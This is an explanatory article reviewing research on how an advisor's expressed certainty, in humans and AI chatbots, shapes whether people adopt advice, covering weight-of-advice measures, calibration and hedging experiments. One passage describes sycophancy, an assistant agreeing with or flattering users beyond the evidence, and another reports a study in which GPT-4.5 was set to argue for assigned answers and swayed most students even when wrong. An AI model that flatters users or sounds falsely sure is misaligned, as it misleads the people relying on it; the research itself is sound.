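# How an advisor's expressed certainty shapes whether people adopt AI advice

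## How do researchers measure whether advice is adopted?

People usually have to judge advice without knowing whether it is right, so they often go by surface cues: how sure the advisor sounds, how far the advisor agrees with what they already thought, and how smoothly the advice reads. Psychologists have studied these cues in human advisors for decades. More recently, researchers have studied them in AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from huge quantities of text.

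Suppose a woman has had headaches most afternoons since her office put in new lights. She suspects the lights, based only on the timing, and asks an AI assistant whether she is right. The assistant might write "Yes, the lights are causing your headaches," or it might write "It could be the lights, but screens and poor sleep can do the same, so I'm not sure." The replies differ in expressed certainty, which is how sure an advisor sounds, regardless of how likely the advice is to be right. Phrases that lower expressed certainty, such as "could be" and "I'm not sure," are called hedges. To find out which reply changes her belief more, a researcher needs to know what she believed before and after the reply, and needs a way to quantify the difference.

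### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment. The participant is the judge, and the advisor may be a person, an algorithm or a chatbot. The judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, then gives a final answer. Because the first answer is recorded, researchers can attribute the change to the advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) withheld the advice on a fifth of their trials to check that people didn't improve simply because they were asked twice.

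In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) ran an experiment with 157 British general practitioners. Each doctor read 20 short descriptions of invented patients whose symptoms might point to bowel cancer. For each patient, the doctor estimated how many out of 100 such people would have the cancer, gave a range around that estimate, and said how likely a referral was. The doctor then saw the same patient again with a risk estimate from QCancer, an established cancer risk calculator, and could revise the first answers. Doctors who wanted to keep their answers had to retype them, so that nobody kept them just to save effort.

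### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers mostly use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a judge first estimates 100, hears 160 from the advisor and settles on 120, she has moved 20 of a possible 60, so the weight is 20/60, or 0.33. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it fully, and 0.5 means she settled halfway between her first estimate and the advice.

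An average weight doesn't show how often people compromise. Someone who ignores the advice seven times out of ten and adopts it outright the other three times has an average of 0.3 without ever compromising. The doctors' average was 0.54, but only 12 percent of their final answers were near the midpoint between their own estimate and the algorithm's. They kept their own estimate in 29 percent of cases and copied the algorithm's in 27 percent.

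A weight is negative when a judge moves away from the advice, and above 1 when the judge moves past it. Researchers usually count negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. This affected only 3 percent of the doctors' answers. But in the experiment by Love and colleagues, where people answered by moving a slider, 26 percent of weights fell outside the range, probably because a small slip of the hand changes the weight a lot when the advice is close to the first answer. Some researchers keep the negative values. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, allows weights as low as −1 to distinguish moving away from the advice from ignoring it.

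A more serious problem arises when the advisor and judge agree. If the judge's first estimate is 100 and the advice is also 100, the formula divides by zero and gives no weight. Pálfi and colleagues had to drop 215 of their 3,140 answers from this calculation. Yet the advice may have made the judge much more certain of the first estimate.

In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that advice can make people more confident without changing their estimates. Twenty-seven students estimated the distance by air between pairs of European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A computer then raised or lowered each estimate by 5 to 75 percent and presented the result as the estimate of an earlier participant who had ranked seventh out of 100. When the advice was closest to their own figure,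 students kept that figure about 80 percent of the time, which gives a weight of zero. Their confidence still rose, and it rose most for the closest advice. The gain disappeared once the advice was about 35 to 40 percent away. Five further experiments, the largest with 98 people, produced the same pattern. Similarly, the doctors narrowed the range around their estimate more when the algorithm's estimate was closer to it, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

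*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* points out that people tend to be overconfident before anyone advises them, so agreement from a good advisor can leave them hardly more accurate and even more overconfident. The paper proposes a measure called the influence of advice, which compares the probabilities a person gives to all the possible answers before and after the advice, whereas weight of advice considers only the single best guess.

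The flat "yes" agrees with the woman with the headaches, so a measure based only on movement towards the advisor would record nothing. An assistant prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the evidence warrants, would produce many such cases.

### Agreement, switching and confidence

Some questions, such as whether lights cause headaches, have a yes-or-no answer or a short list of options. For these, the simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advisor's. It is a weak measure because, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out, a match may mean that the person followed the advice or that she already thought so.

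Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring switching, which is how often people change their first answer when the advice contradicts it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general knowledge questions and then saw advice attributed to a language model. The advice contradicted their answers on 39 percent of questions, and they switched on 58 percent of those. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7 to 63.1 percent, because the advice came from earlier participants who had been right about as often as they were. A high switching rate is therefore evidence that the advice influenced people, but it doesn't measure whether they benefited.

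Counting how many people switch answers also misses those who keep their answer but grow surer of it, so many experiments measure confidence too. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which uses a typical design, participants choose between two predictions and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale, both before and after the AI's advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) combines answer and confidence into one scale, from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the assistant's answer), and halves the change. If the assistant recommends B, a student who goes from 20 percent sure of A to 60 percent sure of B moves from −20 to +60, a change of 80 points, and scores 40.

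In their first experiment, 123 students chatted about reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. The researchers had told the model to argue for an assigned answer, and in the last of five conversations it always disagreed with the student. Afterwards, 79 percent of students chose the model's answer, and confidence had moved towards that answer by 33 points on average. Some students might have switched anyway, because the researchers had deliberately picked a question that each student felt unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

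Asking people whether they found advice convincing is easier than measuring whether they adopted it, but it is a poor substitute. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that participants rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisors. The advice was about a donation, and the amounts people finally gave did not differ between those who talked to a model, those who talked to a human and those who received no advice.

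### How much weight people give to advice

The best single figure comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 129 independent samples totaling 17,296 people. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), meaning that people moved on average about two fifths of the way from their initial estimate toward the advice.

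The advisor's reputation made the clearest difference to how far judges moved toward the advice. They moved 32 percent of the way when the description suggested low quality (a novice, for instance), 37 percent when it was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested high quality (such as an expert). Bailey and colleagues treat the gap between low and neutral as no real difference, although their regression put it just inside the usual threshold for significance. They could not properly separate the advisor's reputation from the advisor's actual accuracy because they could code accuracy for only 35 percent of the results. When judges had no information that indicated the advisor's quality, they moved 35 percent of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55 percent on matters of opinion or forecasting, which are closer to a hunch.

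The true average is probably somewhat below 0.39, because some studies with low weights appear to have gone unpublished and counting negative weights as zero raises every average. The search for studies also ended in early 2021, before chatbots were in common use. Few of the studies recorded how confident the advisor was, so the pooled average can't show whether sounding sure makes people more likely to adopt advice. The average does seem to apply reasonably well to AI advisors. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, reports weights of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

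### Why people underweight advice

Researchers call a weight of 0.39 too low because people could often do better by averaging their own estimate with the advisor's, which means a weight of 0.5. If judge and advisor are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, some of the mistakes cancel, so the average of the two estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either one. If the advisor is more accurate, the best weight is higher than 0.5.

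Psychologists' explanations for why people discount advice include anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and adjust too little, and the fact that people know their own reasons but can't see the advisor's. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) argue that neither is enough, citing experiments in which people still discounted advice that arrived before they had formed any estimate, or when they had no reasons of their own. They propose instead that people are very confident in their own judgment and have little trust in the advisor's.

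In one set of studies, participants guessed the number of coins in a glass. In the first study, participants knew nothing about the advisor and gave the advice an average weight of 0.24. Their confidence in their own guesses and their trust in the advisor together accounted for about half of the variation between people. Blurring the photographs made participants less confident, and the weight rose from 0.36 to 0.45. When participants were told that the advisor was a trained expert, the weight was 0.51, compared with 0.20 for a novice. The expert's advice was also more accurate, though, and participants may have noticed, which may explain part of the difference. An influence of confidence and trust is still consistent with the results for the doctors, who gave more than half the weight to a validated medical calculator. If people treat a confident advisor as more knowledgeable, a habit known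 as the confidence heuristic, then a surer tone should raise both trust and the weight given to the advice.

### Confidence, accuracy and reliance

An AI assistant's internal confidence, expressed certainty and accuracy are easy to confuse. Internal confidence is how strongly the model's computation favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds, and accuracy is whether the answer is true. If the woman's question were asked ten times, the model might name the lights as the cause in six replies and her screen in four, each time without hedging. If she asked only once, she would see one of these replies and not know that the others could differ. Ibrahim and colleagues note that readers take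 an unhedged statement as a confident one, and that language models often present invented facts as confidently as real ones.

Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches how often the advisor is right. An advisor who says "I'm 80 percent sure" a hundred times is well calibrated if about eighty of those answers are right, and overconfident if only sixty are. Even the well-calibrated advisor will be wrong on about twenty of the hundred questions.

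Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the advisor. A weight of 0.4 could reflect either, so researchers need to know the correct answer to tell which. In a study by Love and colleagues, 89 participants judged the proportions of two colours in a display and learned the true figure after every trial. While the machine's recommendations missed by less than one percentage point on average, people gave them a weight of 0.57. The weight fell to 0.32 when the recommendations got much worse, and recovered only to 0.46 once they were good again. People were right to react to the worse recommendations, but they underrelied on the machine in the last stretch, when their final answers missed by 1.8 points and copying the machine would have reduced the error to 0.75.

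For choices between fixed options, researchers in the dermatologist experiment measured separately how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often people kept their own judgment when the advice was wrong. Results from Jones and colleagues show why a single measure is not enough. In the final conversations, students adopted the assistant's answer 82 percent of the time when it was false and 76 percent when it was true, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There was a lot of overreliance and some underreliance, and the students' accuracy did not improve.

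These measures assume clear advice and a known right answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that ordinary chatbot conversations often have neither. The woman may accept the assistant's suggestion to move her desk but doubt its diagnosis. Her view may shift a little with each of five follow-up questions, and nobody may ever establish what caused the headaches. A researcher could still record how sure she was before and after the conversation, and check whether the assistant gave her any evidence that justified the change.

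## Do people give more weight to a confident human advisor?

People usually give more weight to a confident advisor, unless they can easily see how often the advisor has been right. Suppose the woman with the headaches asks two colleagues whether the office lights are the cause. One says they definitely are, and the other says they might be. If she knows nothing else about either colleague, she will probably lean toward the first. Whether that is sensible depends on how certain he sounds when he is wrong, which she can't learn from one answer.

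### The overconfident stock advisor

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. The usual statement of it comes from Paul Price and Eric Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In each of their three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two always leaned the same way on a stock, but the overconfident advisor added 15 percentage points, saying 80 percent when the other said 65.

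*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a Wake Forest University press release, reports that two thirds of students said they would rather hire the overconfident one of two advisors, even though both had picked the right direction for 18 of 24 stocks. Students also thought that this advisor knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. The preference seemed to be stronger among students who enjoy thinking hard, so mental laziness is not an obvious explanation.

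The students may have had a better excuse than the heuristic suggests. Whenever a stock rises, a forecast of 80 percent looks closer to the truth than one of 65 percent, so the overconfident advisor looked closer on 18 of the 24 stocks. The harm from overconfidence shows up only in the average. If stocks with a forecast of 65 percent do rise 65 percent of the time, and each forecast is scored by the square of its distance from the outcome, so that lower is better, then saying 65 percent scores 0.2275 on average and saying 80 percent scores 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about stocks would also score 0.25 by saying 50 percent every time. Few people would notice this difference while reading 24 forecasts.

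The students also had no money at stake and made no forecasts of their own. The experiments show which advisor people liked and thought knowledgeable, but not whether they would have adopted that advisor's forecasts.

### From knowledge to confidence to persuasion

Price and Stone gave their two advisors the same knowledge, so students gained nothing by choosing the surer one. Outside the laboratory, people often sound sure because they know something. The economic theorists Thomas and McFadyen analyzed this case in 1995. They considered two people who want the same outcome but have evidence of different strength that they can't easily put into words. If both speak with a confidence that matches their evidence, the one with weaker evidence does best to defer to the other. The argument fails when their interests diverge, so a used-car dealer's confidence in a car shouldn't reassure the buyer.

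Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, ran the first experiments to test both whether better evidence makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more influential. In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the partner couldn't see. On the key trials, one likeness strongly resembled one of the photographs (the target) and the other resembled none of them. The students talked for up to two minutes, then each chose a photograph and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They earned 40 pence each if both chose the target, 20 pence each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

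The second experiment replaced the faces with geometric shapes. Each student had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, and one student in each pair saw a third shape that made the answer much easier to see. The third experiment used the shapes again, but half the pairs talked face to face while the other half typed messages from separate rooms.

| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, talking or typing |
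|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 | 82 | 78 |
| Confidence with strong / weak evidence | 70 / 57 | 84 / 68 | 82 / 71 |
| Both chose the answer of the partner with strong evidence | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Both chose the answer of the partner with weak evidence | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| Partners disagreed | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Effect of evidence on confidence (partial η²) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Effect of evidence on persuasion (partial η²) | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

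Partial eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in an outcome that one factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors in the design. Values above 0.9 are very rare in psychology, and the value for shapes is that high partly because of how the researchers counted persuasion. They included every agreement on the better-informed partner's answer, but with only two shapes to choose from, the other partner would often have picked the same one anyway. In a pilot study where people chose alone, those with strong evidence picked the target shape 90.5 percent of the time and those with weak evidence 53 percent. Two such people choosing independently would both pick it on about 48 percent of trials. Conversation raised that to 86 percent, a big improvement but smaller than the effect size would lead readers to expect.

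The faces give a cleaner comparison because a lucky match among nine photographs is unlikely. People with a poor likeness picked the target 7 percent of the time when they chose alone and 60 percent of the time after talking to a partner with a good likeness. Partners with a poor likeness had a smaller effect on people with a good one, who picked the target 73 percent of the time alone and 66 percent of the time after talking.

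The design probably made people more willing to defer than they would be in ordinary life. Students earned nothing if they disagreed but 20 pence if they agreed on a wrong face, so a student with weak evidence had a reason to go along with almost anyone. And because Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence and let the students talk freely, some of the persuasion in the face task may have come from reasons, such as a description of an earring, rather than confidence.

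Students discussed reasons much less in the shape task, where a whole conversation might be one student suggesting "A?" and the other agreeing. Typing worked as well as talking, so tone of voice and facial expression can't have been essential. It did matter who suggested an answer first. Students with strong evidence did so on 73 percent of trials, and students who went first more often also persuaded their partners more often (a correlation of about 0.4), whether their evidence was strong or weak. A person with weak evidence who answers quickly can therefore be more persuasive too. Among students with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities were also more persuasive.

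### When is it sound to trust a confident advisor?

A short calculation shows how much a listener should read into confidence. It uses odds, the chance that the advisor's answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after hearing "sure" = odds before × P("sure" | right) / P("sure" | wrong)

The likelihood ratio is how often an advisor says "sure" when right, divided by how often the advisor says it when wrong. If an advisor says "sure" with 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, the ratio is 2, so hearing "sure" doubles the odds that the answer is right.

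Suppose this advisor answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. She sounds sure about 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and unsure about the other 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. She is therefore right 86 percent of the time when she sounds sure (60 of 70) but only half the time when she sounds unsure, so people have good reason to give her advice more weight when she sounds sure and less when she doesn't.

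An advisor who always says "sure" has a ratio of 1, because he is as likely to say it when he is wrong as when he is right. He may still be worth following if he is usually right, but his confidence adds no information. If the colleague who blames the lights says "definitely" about everything, the woman should treat his answer like any other guess from him. She also shouldn't multiply the odds again each time he repeats it, because repetition isn't new evidence.

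For shapes, a student suggested an answer first on 73 percent of trials with strong evidence and 27 percent with weak evidence. Answering first therefore multiplied the odds that a student was the one with strong evidence by roughly 2.7. It made sense in that setting to defer to the faster partner, although the students may not have reasoned this way.

The ratio measures discrimination, which is how well an advisor's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An advisor can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Price and Stone's overconfident advisor, for example, adds 15 points to every forecast, which leaves the forecasts in the same order. A client who knew this could subtract the 15 points and recover the original forecasts. The overconfidence does harm when a client who doesn't know about it takes the higher numbers as a sign that this advisor knows more than a more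 careful one.

Some listeners seem to notice whether an advisor's confidence varies. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that advisors who make several predictions can look more expert by lowering their average confidence, provided that they also vary it more. This fits the calculation, since people have more reason to heed an advisor's confidence if she sometimes sounds unsure. The paper also reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's finding about students who enjoy thinking, though enjoying thinking and stopping to reflect are different traits.

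### What happens when listeners learn the advisor's record?

To estimate the likelihood ratio, a listener needs to know how confident the advisor sounded on past answers and which of them were right. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave people a little of this information about invented witnesses to a car accident in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to a British Psychological Society summary, people first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The confident witness's mistake lowers the likelihood ratio because it is evidence that the witness sounds sure even when wrong, while a hesitant mistake provides no such evidence.

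In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) followed this with two experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses to an accident. Credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched her accuracy; neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. The researchers concluded that people presume an advisor is well calibrated until they see evidence against it. If so, the confidence heuristic is a reasonable default for someone with no other information.

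Giving up the presumption takes effort, however. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a paper on how young children choose whom to trust, describes another experiment in which two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One sounded sure both times, and the other only when she was right. Both then made new statements confidently. Adults believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy. Five- and six-year-olds believed the one who had always sounded sure, and so did adults who had to do a second mental task at the same time.

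All of these experiments asked people whom they believed in an invented story. Sah and colleagues also measured whether people adopted advice, and offered prizes for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each photograph, participants divided their confidence among ten-pound weight bands, saw an advisor's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the advisor had seen a full-body photograph. Confident advisors said they were about 95 percent sure of their band, and unsure advisors about 30 percent. Within each group, half of the advisors were right about all of the first five photographs and half were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. For the last five, they saw advice without any statement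 of confidence and received no feedback.

Sounding sure raised the average credibility rating of advisors who had been right from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered that of advisors who had been wrong from 2.84 to 2.23, as the witness studies would predict. But when deciding how far to move toward the advice, people who could see the record followed accuracy and largely ignored confidence. The weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and it was about the same for confident advisors (0.67) as for unsure ones (0.71). These weights are well above the usual 0.39, probably because the advisors had seen a better photograph. The formula also ignored direction, so moving away from the advice counted as being persuaded by it.

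### Why overconfidence can pay

Outside an experiment, advisors rarely come with a record of their answers. In their second study, Sah and colleagues gave 377 people five photographs and varied how easily they could check the advisor's accuracy. One group learned after each photograph how far off the advisor had been, and a second group was never told. A third group could find out by giving up one of the two lottery tickets, at most, that they could earn from each photograph.

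With free feedback, the earlier results replicated: accurate advisors had more influence, and confidence made no reliable difference. Without feedback, people gave confident advisors a weight of 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60, regardless of who was right. This was reasonable, because someone who says she is 95 percent sure deserves more weight than someone who says 30 percent if both mean what they say, and people had no evidence that the advisors were misstating their confidence.

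The results are more worrying for the group that had to pay for feedback. People with a confident advisor bought feedback 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for people with an unsure advisor, and only 35 percent of those with a confident advisor bought any. They were therefore less likely to discover their advisor's mistakes. People who never paid gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42. Among those who paid at least once, confidence made no difference, with weights of 0.67 and 0.68. People chose whether to pay, so other differences between buyers and non-buyers may explain part of this pattern.

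In the paying group as a whole, the weight of advice was higher for confident advisors (0.77) than for unsure ones (0.54), even though ratings of credibility did not depend reliably on how confident the advisor was.

An inaccurate advisor lost about 0.59 points of credibility by sounding sure when feedback was free, and confident advisors gained about 0.34 points when there was no feedback. As a rough estimate from these figures, an advisor who is often wrong gains credibility by sounding sure as long as fewer than about 37 percent of listeners check. An advisor who only wants influence risks even less, because sounding sure didn't reliably reduce the weight people gave to advice, even when people could see the advisor's errors. Many professional advisors are paid when clients act on their advice, whether or not it turns out well.

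Checking an advisor's accuracy is often harder than giving up a lottery ticket. Management consultants and political candidates tend to make forecasts that are vague or take years to test, and matters of opinion may have no agreed answer to check against. Hunches like the woman's are also hard to check, so her colleague can keep sounding sure without ever being shown wrong.

### An unsure advisor is different from uncertain advice

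An advisor can be honest about uncertainty by describing her own confidence ("I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win") or the probability of the event ("there is a 57 percent chance that the Cubs will win"). The first statement suggests that she may not know much, but even the best-informed person could make the second, because nobody knows for certain who will win a baseball game.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether people treat the two differently in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), a set of 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people saw advice and then forecast an uncertain event. They then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). Many of the forecasts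 were about basketball or baseball games played that day, and the advice came from betting markets, so it was always good. The following results for the different wordings come from *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the results at length.

| Wording | How people rated it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" before the advice | Worse than the same advice without it |
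| "I am very confident that…" before the advice | Better than the same advice without it |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better than "The Cubs will win" |
| "There is about a 57% chance…" | Better than "The Cubs will win" |
| "I am 57% confident that…" | The same as "The Cubs will win" |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 points | No worse than a single figure |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse than "The Cubs will win" |

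People marked advisors down for saying they were unsure, but not for giving a probability or a range, except when the advisor said "probably." That "probably" is a word and not a number can't be the only reason, because people did not mind advice that one team was "more likely" to win. Perhaps people hear "probably" as hedging and "more likely" as a comparison of two teams, but these results don't establish that.

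In the last two studies, people chose between two advisors. When one gave a definite prediction and the other an approximate chance, about five in six people preferred the one who gave the approximate chance, whichever advisor that was. A laboratory study in the same set found that people liked uncertain advice better, relative to certain advice, when the stated probability was higher. This may help reconcile these results with those of Sah and colleagues, whose unsure advisors also used numbers but still had less influence when there was no feedback. Those advisors were only about 30 percent sure, and they were estimating a stranger's weight, which a better judge might have known, whereas a forecaster who gives a team a 57 percent chance may be as certain as anyone could be.

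Even when an advisor claims to be completely sure, credibility may depend on whether the advisor describes themselves or the event as certain, as the title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) indicates. Rude (2023) similarly predicts that experts' forecasts will seem more credible as a single figure when the question has a knowable answer, and as a range when it turns on chance. But in five experiments reported in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Woo (2025) found that people paid only limited attention to whether an advisor's wording suited the kind of uncertainty they faced.

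### Do people adopt advice that admits uncertainty?

The 2018 studies mostly measured liking. People were no less likely to agree with uncertain advice, but they made their forecasts only after seeing the advice, so the studies could not measure whether it changed their minds. Gaertig and Simmons themselves later noted that research on this question had focused on how people evaluate advisors and had not directly measured how far people follow them.

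*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants first predicted basketball, baseball or football scores, deaths from COVID-19, or the preferences of 100 strangers. They then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human advisor. At least half of the participants in each study also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true answer. For a football game, the advisor might give a best guess of 45 total points and a 75 percent chance of between 30 and 60. In most studies, people then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's for a cash bonus. In two studies, the researchers measured the weight of advice.

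In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often, or gave it more weight, when it came with an interval. The difference was small, and statistically significant in seven studies. In the sports studies, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advisor's prediction, and for COVID-19 deaths the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52. In the largest study on football, with 3,842 people, the share who chose the advisor's prediction rose from 30.4 to 33.1 percent. These results are good evidence that adding an interval doesn't make people less likely to follow advice, but weaker evidence that it makes them much more likely to do so.

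In the study of strangers' preferences, people chose the advisor's guess 34.8 percent of the time when it came alone, 40.6 percent when it came with a 75 percent interval, and 40.8 percent when it came with a wider 95 percent interval. The width hardly mattered, perhaps because an interval doesn't reduce expressed certainty the way "I'm not sure" does. An advisor who sees a 95 percent chance that between 46 and 66 people out of 100 prefer politics to sports is very sure of a modest claim. People also rated the same guess as slightly more accurate when it came with an interval.

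Intervals may also work by showing people that their own estimate is implausible. When a person's first estimate of COVID-19 deaths lay outside the model's interval, seeing the interval raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56. When the estimate lay inside, seeing the interval lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37, perhaps because people took it as permission to keep their estimate. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but in eight of the 11 studies where they could make it, intervals significantly increased adoption among people whose estimates fell outside.

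In one baseball study, every prediction from the human advisor was a random number between 13 and 26 hits, yet adding an interval raised the share of predictions that people adopted from 31.1 to 35.4 percent. Another baseball study compared good advice with random advice, and the small effect of the interval did not differ between them. Stating a range can therefore make an advisor look careful even when the advisor has no relevant knowledge. The participants risked only a small bonus, and all lived in the United States. Gaertig and Simmons caution that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions.

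None of these studies shows how people respond when an unsure advisor agrees with them, because the researchers either dropped such cases or asked only whose number to submit. Woo looked at confidence directly in three further experiments. When the information was unclear, a highly confident advisor made people more confident by agreeing with them and less confident by disagreeing. When the information was clear but the advisor sounded unsure, people often became less confident even though the advisor agreed with them. This happened most consistently when they had been much more confident than an advisor they believed to be an expert. So if a lighting engineer told the woman with the headaches "it could be the lights, but I'm not sure," she might end up less certain than before she asked.

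## When an AI says it is unsure, do people rely on it less?

People rely somewhat less on an AI's answer when it begins with "I'm not sure, but," though most still go along with it. In the experiment that most later work builds on, hedges like this lowered agreement with the AI from 81 to 75 percent. Whether that helps people depends on how often the AI is right and which answers it hedges.

### The reference experiment

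Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few would know the answer to and that a quick search wouldn't settle. Three groups saw answers from "AI system A," a fictional search engine built on a language model. The answers, four right and four wrong, came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so the experiment tests how people react to wording, not how accurate assistants are now.

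The first group saw the AI's original answers, which began with "yes" or "no." For the second group, the researchers replaced this opening in half of the answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me." The third group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like." The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. A fourth group did not see the AI's answers. All four groups could search the web.

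Participants gave only a final answer, so Kim and colleagues measured how often that answer matched the AI's. The group without the AI served as a baseline for how often people would have matched its answers anyway.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
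| Accuracy when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often, and were significantly more accurate, than people who saw unhedged answers from the AI. Agreement was also lower and accuracy higher with impersonal hedges, but those differences could be due to chance. Unhedged answers raised agreement by 22.5 points over the group without the AI, and first-person hedges removed only about a quarter of that increase.

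In an unplanned analysis, the gain in accuracy came almost entirely from questions the AI got wrong. People who saw first-person hedges still got fewer than half of those questions right, while people without AI got 65 percent right. People without AI reported doing their own web search for 93 percent of questions, compared with 19 percent for those who saw unhedged answers. Much of the harm probably came from people not looking further.

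First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant therefore has a reason to avoid these hedges, even if they make users more accurate.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

First-person hedges look more effective in these results, but each group that saw hedges also saw unhedged answers, and comparing the two within each group gives a different result.

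| | First-person group: unhedged / hedged answers | Impersonal group: unhedged / hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 79.5% / 73.4% | 84.7% / 70.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.9% / 89.2% | 94.8% / 83.1% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 43.6% / 52.0% | 32.8% / 48.0% |

When the AI introduced an answer with an impersonal hedge, agreement with that answer fell by 14 points, a statistically significant drop. When it used a first-person hedge, agreement fell by 6 points, which could be due to chance.

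The two sets of results are compatible because the groups treated unhedged answers differently. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group got the question right 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. First-person hedges seem to have made people wary of all the system's answers, and impersonal hedges only of the hedged ones. People in the impersonal group may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, since they agreed with 85 percent of unhedged answers, compared with 81 percent in the group that saw no hedges.

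This explanation is tentative because each group had just over 90 people, and when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person.

Participants' explanations fit the idea, though. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21 percent of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (52 percent against 41 percent). Gaertig and Simmons similarly found that people rated human advisors lower for saying they were unsure, but not for giving the odds of an uncertain event.

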